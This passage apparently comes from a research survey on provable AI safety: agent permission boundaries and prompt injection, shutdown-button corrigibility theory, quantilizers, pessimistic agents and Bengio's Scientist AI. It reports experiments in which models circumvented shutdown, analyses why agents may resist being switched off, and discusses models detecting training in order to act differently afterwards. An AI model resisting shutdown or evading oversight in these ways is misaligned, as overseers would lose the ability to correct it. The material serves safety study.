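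Even a nontrivial property may be too weak. The file rule requires each path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If Dafny compares only the characters, "/work/../private/diary" satisfies the rule for a workspace called "/work", although ".." means "go up one folder" and the path leads outside the workspace. The framework would have to resolve such paths before checking them.

### Permitted actions with harmful results

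Proofs about an agent's boundary can cover which files it reads, whom it writes to and which calls it makes. Moon and Varshney argue that many of the most serious harms, including copying a model's weights to an outside server and making irreversible payments, must cross such a boundary. They exclude deception and manipulation, which depend on what a text means.

An agent allowed to email Ann's accountant can send him false figures, and one allowed to edit her company's software can introduce a security flaw. Even an agent with no tools can give Ann dangerous medical advice, which she may follow. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't check the text it shows to people. A summary could therefore repeat an attacker's instruction, and the reader might carry it out.

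The guarantee also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. If one of them is "run any program", a proof that the agent takes only permitted actions guarantees very little. The programs themselves would have to be checked, and no sound checker can approve every safe program. But a narrow set of permitted actions rules out many useful tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google and elsewhere who openly accept this limitation and deliberately design agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

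Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the job. An assistant that pays regular bills to known companies needs few permissions, so restricting it barely reduces its usefulness, and one successful attack could be expensive. For a general office assistant, losing anywhere near half its tasks would be hard to accept.

Better models lose less when held to a fixed plan, but they also resist more attacks on their own. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacks without CaMeL. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.4%, and it covers only the attacks in the benchmark. In a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

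Practitioners seem to want limits on permissions more than proofs about them. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. One of the paper's authors runs a company that sells oversight tools for agents, but the participants did the ranking. A proof adds most when an agent has few permissions and the policy is easy to state. An agent that needs broad permissions to do its job has the means to cause harm, so its safety depends much more on what it is trying to achieve.

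## An agent that accepts being switched off

An AI agent with broad permissions may be able to change passwords, copy itself to another computer or persuade somebody to leave it running. An off switch makes such an agent fail-safe only if the agent leaves the switch working. Researchers have therefore looked for agents that have no reason to interfere with the switch. Such an agent would be intrinsically safe in this one respect, even if it were able to resist.

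### Why most goals favour staying on

A robot doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot earns one point for delivering coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It earns 0.9 points on average if it leaves the switch alone and 1 point if it disables the switch. The same calculation applies to a robot that delivers letters or cures diseases.

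In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues generalized this argument. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains, mathematical models often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so an agent that enters it gives up all its other options. If an agent could end up in any of ten states, including shutdown, and each was equally likely to be best for its goal, shutdown would be best for only one goal in ten. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the argument to trained agents in unfamiliar situations.

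In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that such results rely on strong assumptions. Krakovna and Kramár treat every goal that fits the training data as equally likely, even if it would lead to strange behaviour in other situations. Real networks generalise, so one that has learned to follow some requests will probably follow similar ones. An agent may also have several goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, that goal can outweigh the advantage of staying on.

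The experimental evidence is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to shut down. Unclear instructions therefore probably explain much of the resistance, though it is still worrying that an off switch depends on careful wording.

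### Five criteria for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They studied the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. They wanted a utility function that meets five criteria:

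1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. Any new agents or subsystems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious design uses one utility function, U_N, for normal operation and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the button. It is hard to choose how large that reward should be. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from normal operation. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it is worth 500, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the value at exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's expected score from normal operation changes.

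Utility indifference, a technique proposed by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, adjusts the value automatically. After an action a, the agent's utility is

U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a) if someone does,

where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

E[…] means the expected value. If the agent expects 100 points from normal operation and 5 from shutting down, the correction is 95, so both cases are worth 100. If it later expects 150 from normal operation, the correction rises to 145. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

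They also found two serious flaws. Suppose the agent is writing software for the machines on a building site. Software that obeys the shutdown button is worth 100 points in normal operation, while software that ignores it is slightly simpler to write and worth 101. If someone presses the button, machines running the simpler software keep moving, an outcome worth −1,000 under U_S. The correction is then 101 + 1,000, and adding it to −1,000 brings the agent's value for this outcome back to 101. The agent therefore chooses the software that ignores the button, however bad the consequences, which violates the fourth criterion.

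The other flaw appears when the agent can make the button press depend on luck. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 points for heads and none for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 points from normal operation, and the correction makes shutdown worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third criterion. If people tended to press the button after outcomes the agent rated highly, it would have a similar incentive to stop them, which would violate the second.

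Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin, but the problem with the machines was harder to fix. Holtman later designed a safety layer that gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts (*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, 2019). The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", and Holtman warns that a hostile one may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features.

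### The off-switch game

Under utility indifference, the designers must cancel out the effects of a button press. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the press as information. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the proposed action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect human would allow the action only when it was good, so deferring to one is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A human who errs 20% of the time allows a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so deferring is worth

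0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

The robot therefore leaves the switch working and asks. Now suppose it becomes more confident that the action is good and puts the probability at 0.95.

| Robot's choice | Value at probability 0.6 | Value at probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

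The robot still defers to a perfect human, but it now acts without asking the human who makes mistakes. With these payoffs, it stops deferring to that person once the probability passes 8/9 (about 0.89).

We can see why from what the robot would believe after a press. At 0.6, a press by the fallible human lowers the action's expected value to about −12, so the robot has good reason to stop. At 0.95, the press lowers the value only to about +5, because the robot thinks the person is more likely to have made a mistake. The action still seems worth taking, so the robot would rather not give the person the chance to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

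The main theorem in "The Off-Switch Game" assumes that the human is perfectly rational, switching the robot off exactly when its action would do harm, and that the robot is trying to maximise the human's utility. Deferring to the human is then never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result. A robot that is certain of the action's value defers only if the human is rational.

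Designers can't simply make the robot very uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a tradeoff in which a robot that is too certain has less incentive to defer to an irrational human, but one that is too uncertain is inefficient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain reduces value more when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, investigate for itself, and then decide.

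### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty is well founded. In 2017, AI safety researcher Ryan Carey showed that the robot can lose its incentive to obey if programmers make a mistake in its prior (its beliefs before it observes the human) or in the list of things that people might want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open how results like the theorem depend on the prior.

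Suppose the action is good with probability 0.6, but a programming error makes the robot start from 0.95. If it can choose whether to ask, it acts without asking, and the average result is −2 instead of the +3.2 that deferring would have produced. Leaving the true preference off the robot's list of possibilities would be a worse error. The robot would then explain every press of the off switch as a mistake, and no amount of evidence could correct it.

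Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry with the example of an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. The agent would willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but they still expected it to resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

The off-switch game doesn't make a robot fail-safe against errors in its beliefs about what people want. People need the switch most when those beliefs are wrong, and the same error can remove the robot's reason to leave the switch alone. Carey suggested looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, so that obedience wouldn't depend on getting the whole prior right. A verified fallback controller is one such module, though its proof doesn't cover an agent that can disable it.

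### Thornley's theorems

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which features of an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with its own shutdown. He proved three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses a shutdown button. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the theorems show that agents meeting modest-looking conditions often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

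Thorstad lists the six conditions behind the first theorem. The first three concern consistency: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available; if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C; and it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. The fourth is that swapping one outcome for another it likes equally makes no difference to it. The fifth is that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. The sixth is that it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

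Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The other two theorems show, roughly, that a useful agent will often have one of these preferences, and that a more patient agent will give up more to act on it. Patience matters because the benefits of staying on mostly come later.

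Thorstad objects that the model leaves out the request to shut down. If people urgently ask an agent to stop, it should conclude that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes may also care whether it disobeyed an order. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike tampering with the button. Thorstad replies that agents need this training only if they would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe after being warned. Thorstad's objection is a fair criticism of predicting disaster from the theorem. But a safety proof based on it would have the same weakness as one based on the off-switch game, because the agent must draw the right conclusion from the request and care about it.

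### Preferences only between equal lengths

The first theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference between being on and being off. An agent could lack a preference because it is indifferent, but then a small gain would create one. If it is indifferent between shutting down now and staying on to earn £100, it will prefer staying on to earn £101. Thornley proposes using incomplete preferences instead, where a small gain to one option may not make it preferred. For example, someone may have no preference between working as a teacher and working as a chef, and still have none after the teacher's salary rises by £100.

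Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the complete course of events up to shutdown. A POST agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a property called Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is.

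Suppose a trading agent has an even chance of being shut down today, with £3 earned, or next month, with £50 earned. For £1, it can bribe someone to cut the chance of shutdown today to 10%. An ordinary profit-maximising agent pays, because the bribe raises its average profit from £26.50 to £44.30. A POST agent compares the options separately for each shutdown date. The bribe would leave it with £2 instead of £3 if shutdown comes today, and £49 instead of £50 if it comes next month, so it doesn't pay.

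By this argument, the agent would not give up anything to resist shutdown, but if it could interfere without giving anything up, it would have no reason either for or against doing so. The argument probably still helps in practice, because hiding an attempt to resist usually takes some effort.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to train this behaviour in simple programs that collect coins in a small grid. A button in the grid delays shutdown. The training reward, called DReST, shrinks each time the agent repeats a length it has recently chosen, so the agent earns most by varying the length. The researchers use two measures. Neutrality is

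−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

summed over the possible lengths l. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in the same number of steps, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The agents learned to score well on both.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with larger neural networks and with language models. On grids not used in training, their agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm. The language models then faced a new kind of task in which they could accept a loss to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues report that training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen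 model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports that four language models gave answers that influenced shutdown 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained on a conventional reward. When there was little to gain, the difference was 17 to 27 points. These results are encouraging for a setting unlike the training tasks. But a fully neutral agent would never give something up to influence shutdown, and the trained Qwen model still assigned that option a probability of almost a third.

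Thorstad's main objection to the proposal is that neutrality can waste any amount of value when a longer run would do more good. For example, an agent in a grid might be able to collect one coin before shutdown, or two if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. A conventional agent always presses the button and collects two. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both score a perfect 1 for usefulness, because the measure only compares runs of equal length. If the delay made 100 coins available, the neutral agent would average about 50 while the conventional one collected 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. How much the objection matters depends on how often an agent's job includes deciding how long to run.

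### Nayebi's ordered utilities

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps the utility function but gives safety much more weight than the task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the utility function is a weighted sum of five terms. The agent can ask a person to approve an action, act without asking, or shut itself off. The weights below are one example that satisfies Nayebi's conditions, if task scores lie between −1 and 1 and every irreversible action lowers the caution score by at least half a point.

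| Term | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for asking, −1 for acting without asking or shutting itself off | 10 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the chance that the switch works stays the same, down to −1 | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 6 |
| Caution | 0 if the action leaves future options open, down to −1 | 5 |
| Task | −1 to +1 | 1 |

The agent gains 20 points for deference by asking instead of acting. Acting could score at most 12 points more for truthfulness, 5 more for caution and 2 more for the task, or 19 in total. It can't score more for keeping the switch working, because asking already does that. The agent therefore always asks, whatever the task offers. Nayebi proves that an agent with such weights meets the single-step versions of the shutdown criteria exactly.

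He also proves a bound for an agent that has learned its utility function imperfectly. In the single-step case, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. It is 3.2 for the weights above. If both errors are 0.01 points, the bound is 16%. That is a demanding standard, because total scores range from −29 to 17. An error of 0.01 in the deference score alone becomes 0.1 after weighting, which pushes the bound above 100% and makes it useless. Larger weights can help only up to a point, because they magnify errors in the safety terms too.

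The multi-step version applies to an agent that multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is less than 1. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is roughly the sum of the weights. But the margin for caution can't exceed the weight on caution, and Nayebi's other conditions make M more than 4.5 times that weight. So γ must be below 0.1, which means a reward one step away counts less than a tenth as much as an immediate one. The bound also includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per step, which exceeds a billion after ten steps. The theorem therefore provides very little assurance about agents that plan ahead, which have the most reason to resist shutdown.

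Nayebi also shows that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, and the reverse. His guarantee that people benefit on average assumes an overseer who stops every action that looks worse than shutting down. His agent asks for approval at every step, which could lead to the same careless approvals as CaMeL's requests.

Soares and colleagues had warned against adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that would otherwise gain by misleading people has a reason to look for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. Nayebi's weights remove the incentive if the five scores measure what they should, but if a score misses something, the agent may still gain by exploiting the omission.

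Nayebi assumes that any agent his agent creates inherits the same five terms. An attacker could overwrite them, so he also considers whether anyone could check an altered agent. No verifier can always tell whether an agent will ever violate the criteria. For any program P, one could build an agent that runs P and does something forbidden if and only if P finishes. Checking that agent would mean determining whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Nayebi proves that a randomised procedure can check for violations within a limited number of steps in a practical amount of time, but this leaves open what the agent does after those steps.

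### From an idealised agent to a trained network

Each of these theorems assumes an agent whose utility function or preferences are known. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, and many different preferences could produce the same behaviour in training. The network verifiers that worked for ACAS Xu can't check whether a model has the required preferences either, because nobody has expressed "has no preference between trajectories of different lengths" as a formula over a network's inputs and outputs.

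Nayebi says the remaining task is ordinary machine learning, in which developers need reliable signals for each of the five terms. He suggests measuring deference by the probability the model gives to a token that stops its output, and truthfulness by checking the model's statements against reference sources. He says the signals for truthfulness and caution work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, but agents that use tools for hours will need much more training data.

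It is also uncertain whether training tends to produce corrigible agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contrasts Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference would make corrigibility stable and self-correcting with Joe Carlsmith's analysis of whether training produces "schemers", which protect their own goals. Carlsmith leaves the question open, and no result settles it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in 2016 that repeated interruptions need not affect what some learning algorithms learn. The guarantee holds only for those algorithms and in the limit of long training, so it doesn't establish what a given trained agent will do.

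*The Law of Stop* concludes that regulators should rely on permissions and on external controls that don't need the agent's cooperation. Developers can also test for resistance, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test. Such tests can reveal a motive to resist but can't prove its absence. An agent that shuts down every time may have the preferences in Thornley's theorem, or may have learned only that obeying is rewarded in situations like the test. Nobody can yet reliably tell which is true by examining the network's weights.

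## AI designed to hold back: quantilizers and cautious predictors

An off switch is useful only if somebody notices the danger in time. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal as hard as it can may do serious damage before anyone notices. Some researchers have therefore designed systems that limit how hard they pursue any goal, or that only make predictions. These systems perform less well, but the harm they can do has a provable limit.

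### Choosing at random from the best few per cent

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. Suppose someone tells a program to make as much money as possible by trading shares. A maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest score, might find a profitable trade that crashes the market, because the score covers only profit. A quantilizer starts from a trusted baseline, such as the trades a human trader might make, each weighted by how likely the trader is to make it. It ranks these trades by expected profit, keeps the best fraction q and draws one of them at random. With q = 1 it imitates the trader. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to trades the trader might make.

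To derive the limit on harm, write D(a) for the baseline's probability of taking action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. The actions in the best fraction together have probability q under the baseline. The quantilizer takes only these, so each becomes up to 1/q times as likely as before, and all others get probability 0. This gives

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.

Let C(a) be the harm done by action a, which can be any number from zero upwards. Then

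expected harm = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ D(a)C(a)/q = (1/q) × the baseline's expected harm.

The designers only have to trust that the baseline does little harm on average; they don't have to write down C. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that no other strategy with this kind of limit gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer.

Suppose one in a million of the trader's trades would cause a crash. A 0.01-quantilizer then has at most a one in ten thousand chance of causing a crash on each trade. After ten thousand trades, the bound on the total risk reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. The trader's own risk over the same number of trades is about 1%.

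The bound gets worse still if the harm takes several steps. If a crash requires three particular trades in a row, and the trader makes each with probability 1 in 100, the trader would make all three about once in a million tries. But if each trade has the highest score when its turn comes, it fills the top 1% by itself, and the quantilizer makes all three every time. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

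The designers could have the quantilizer draw a whole plan of ten thousand trades from the best 1% of plans. The factor of 100 would then apply to the entire plan, but most of the benefit would disappear. If the trades' scores are independent and follow a bell curve, drawing each trade from the top 1% raises the average score by about 2.67 standard deviations of a single trade's score, compared with only 0.027 when the whole plan is drawn from the top 1%.

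Even for a single decision, it is hard to know how small q should be. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two have a probability of 49% each, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4. The score mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that the third answer has a lot of, so the answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Applying a quantilizer to these numbers gives the following results.

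| Fraction q | Chance of the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Mild selection helps because it replaces the mediocre answer with the good one. Stronger selection increasingly picks the answer whose score is wrong. The designers would have to choose q without seeing the last column, because if they could measure true quality, they wouldn't need a quantilizer.

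### Where a trusted baseline comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the baseline to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but the most extreme optimisation might leave only bad apples to choose from. The comparison works if bad actions are very rare in the baseline. If the trader would make a catastrophic trade one time in a thousand, and that trade has the highest score, a 0.01-quantilizer makes it one time in ten. The bound still holds, but it only limits the risk to 100 times the baseline risk, which was already too high.

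Errors in the score also matter more when they concern things the baseline often does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of drawing several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, a method closely related to quantilizing. With one faulty score, the results got worse from the start as selection increased. Adjusting the outputs within a fixed limit didn't help either. The true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04 while the faulty score reached 0.87.

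The natural baseline is human behaviour, but nobody has a complete list of the actions a person might take and their exact probabilities, so designers have to estimate it from examples. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) did this for three simulated games, using hundreds or thousands of recorded human attempts at each. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over.

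The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true objective in all three games. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game of the three in which the theory provides a guarantee.

Carey also worked out that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if an action can be much worse than its score suggests, but not much better. If hidden benefits and hidden losses can both be unlimited, only exact imitation guarantees anything. *When to use quantilization* treats this second case as the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have very large long-term effects in either direction. A quantilizer could multiply the bad effects while losing the good ones that had balanced them.

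Another worry is that an agent satisfied with a good result might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximizer would be bizarre under the baseline. That is plausible for a quantilizer that trades shares, but less so for one whose baseline is the work of AI engineers.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

A quantilizer relies on its baseline to avoid disasters, whereas the agent designed in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) relies on its own uncertainty. The agent considers many world models (descriptions of how its surroundings respond) and assigns each a probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule as observations come in. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set level β, and follows the plan with the best worst-case result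 across the selected models.

Suppose such an agent runs a greenhouse and β is 0.95. The table shows the reward it expects from two fertilisers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| World model | Weight | New fertiliser | Usual fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2% | 0 | 0.1 |

The first three models have a combined weight of 98%, so the agent ignores the fourth. The new fertiliser has the higher average, but its worst case is 0, compared with 0.4 for the usual one. The agent therefore prefers the usual fertiliser.

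Such an agent would never learn much alone, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe. Before each action, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random according to their weights. The mentor chooses the action if the mentor's expected reward under these models exceeds the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is 0.

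Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run performance at least approaches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event E that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, the agent never causes E for the first time, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

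Here w is the initial weight of the true world model. The number c compares w with the initial weight of a "doomsday" model, which agrees with the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

The proof relies on this doomsday model. Until E happens, the doomsday model and the true model make the same predictions, so any observation that counts against one counts equally against the other. If β is close enough to 1, the doomsday model very probably stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe E in advance or even recognise it when it happens.

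The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. The theorem doesn't distinguish between harmful and beneficial events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave many useful discoveries to its mentor. The theorem also doesn't protect against a mentor who causes the disaster, or against an agent that repeats something risky the mentor once did without bad results.

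The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar situations. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and one worth half a point. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But the agent is practical to compute only for very simple sets of world models, and the performance results hold in the limit, without a bound on how long it takes to get there.

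The same kind of pessimism can make an imitated baseline safer. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers AI systems that earn reward but are penalized for straying from a prediction of what a trusted person would do. Even a good predictor usually leaves some chance of odd behaviour, which the system can exploit. A pessimistic imitator allows much less, because it excludes an action if the person would never take it under even one plausible model. When this excludes too much, the system has to ask for help, and people might have to keep supervising it indefinitely.

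### Bengio's Scientist AI

Cohen and Hutter's agent still pursues reward, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and others, proposes building a highly capable predictor that would be intrinsically safe because it would have no goals. This "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true. It could help with research, including research into safe AI. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action will do harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

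A predictor can acquire something like a goal from its training. If it forecasts a bank run, depositors who read the forecast may withdraw their money and cause the run. Training that rewarded the predictor for accuracy in such cases would teach it to make self-fulfilling forecasts. The proposal therefore fixes the training objective independently of what happens in the real world. Users could also ask only hypothetical questions, such as whether there would be a bank run if nobody saw the forecast.

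Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build such a system. LawZero calls the training rule "consequence invariance". It combines the rule with contextualization, a change to the training data that separates facts from statements about them. For example, "the earth is flat" might become "a forum user wrote that the earth is flat", so the predictor can learn what people claim without adopting their claims or aims. One part of the system generates ideas, and a separate, neutral estimator checks them.

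In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI, so the system was still under development. LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one that developers use in training and one that they sometimes use in operation. LawZero discusses whether a model could use such differences to detect that it is in training, which would make its behaviour in training a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

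A predictor without goals can still give harmful answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) explains that even a perfectly isolated question-answering system can affect the world through its answers, perhaps by persuading its controllers to give it more freedom. One of the paper's remedies is to restrict the system to a short list of answers that are probably safe. A guardrail that can only allow or block an action is restricted in much the same way.

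### How to form a cautious estimate of harm

A guardrail needs an estimate of harm that is unlikely to be too low. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' estimates could hide a minority's correct warning. Taking the highest estimate would be safe, but a single implausible theory could then block every action. They look for an estimate between the average and the highest.

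Suppose an agent is about to close a valve at a water plant, and the guardrail blocks actions with more than a 10% chance of harm. After seeing the data, the guardrail considers three theories.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 8% | 50% | 0.040 |
| C | 2% | 90% | 0.018 |

The weighted average is 6.7%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues propose two rules that are more cautious. The product rule uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product of weight and chance of harm. Here that is theory B, which gives 50%. The shortlist rule keeps every theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all likelier ones, then uses the highest estimate among them. With α = 0.05, the shortlist contains A and B, and the estimate is 50%. Lowering α to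 0.01 adds C and raises the estimate to 90%.

Each rule has a theorem, and both theorems assume that the true theory is among those considered, that it starts with a weight above zero, and that the guardrail calculates the weights correctly. The theorem for the product rule also assumes that the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source. Under these assumptions, the true chance of harm never exceeds the estimate after enough observations, but the theorem gives no way to tell when there have been enough.

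The shortlist rule works even when observations aren't independent. Let p be the true theory's initial weight and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the estimate, for any action at any time. Because the true theory produced the data, the chance that its weight ever drops below δ times its initial value is at most δ. If its weight never drops that far, the true theory stays on the shortlist, so the highest estimate on the list is at least the true chance of harm.

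Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features raised the average payout. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, which made profit conflict with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 turns, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

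When α was close to 0, the shortlist rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. The product rule was similarly conservative. When α was close to 1, the shortlist rule rarely intervened, and it usually underestimated the danger of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding. At values in between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than the weighted average. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per turn, because taking that risk on each of 25 turns leads to an explosion 93% of the time.

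These results are sobering because the simulation met the main assumptions by design. The true list was always among the 1,024, and a computer can easily calculate the weights of so few. The theorem is correct, but a 95% guarantee in this test would require α below about 0.00005, and at such values the guardrail probably blocks nearly everything the agent might do.

### The cost of restraint

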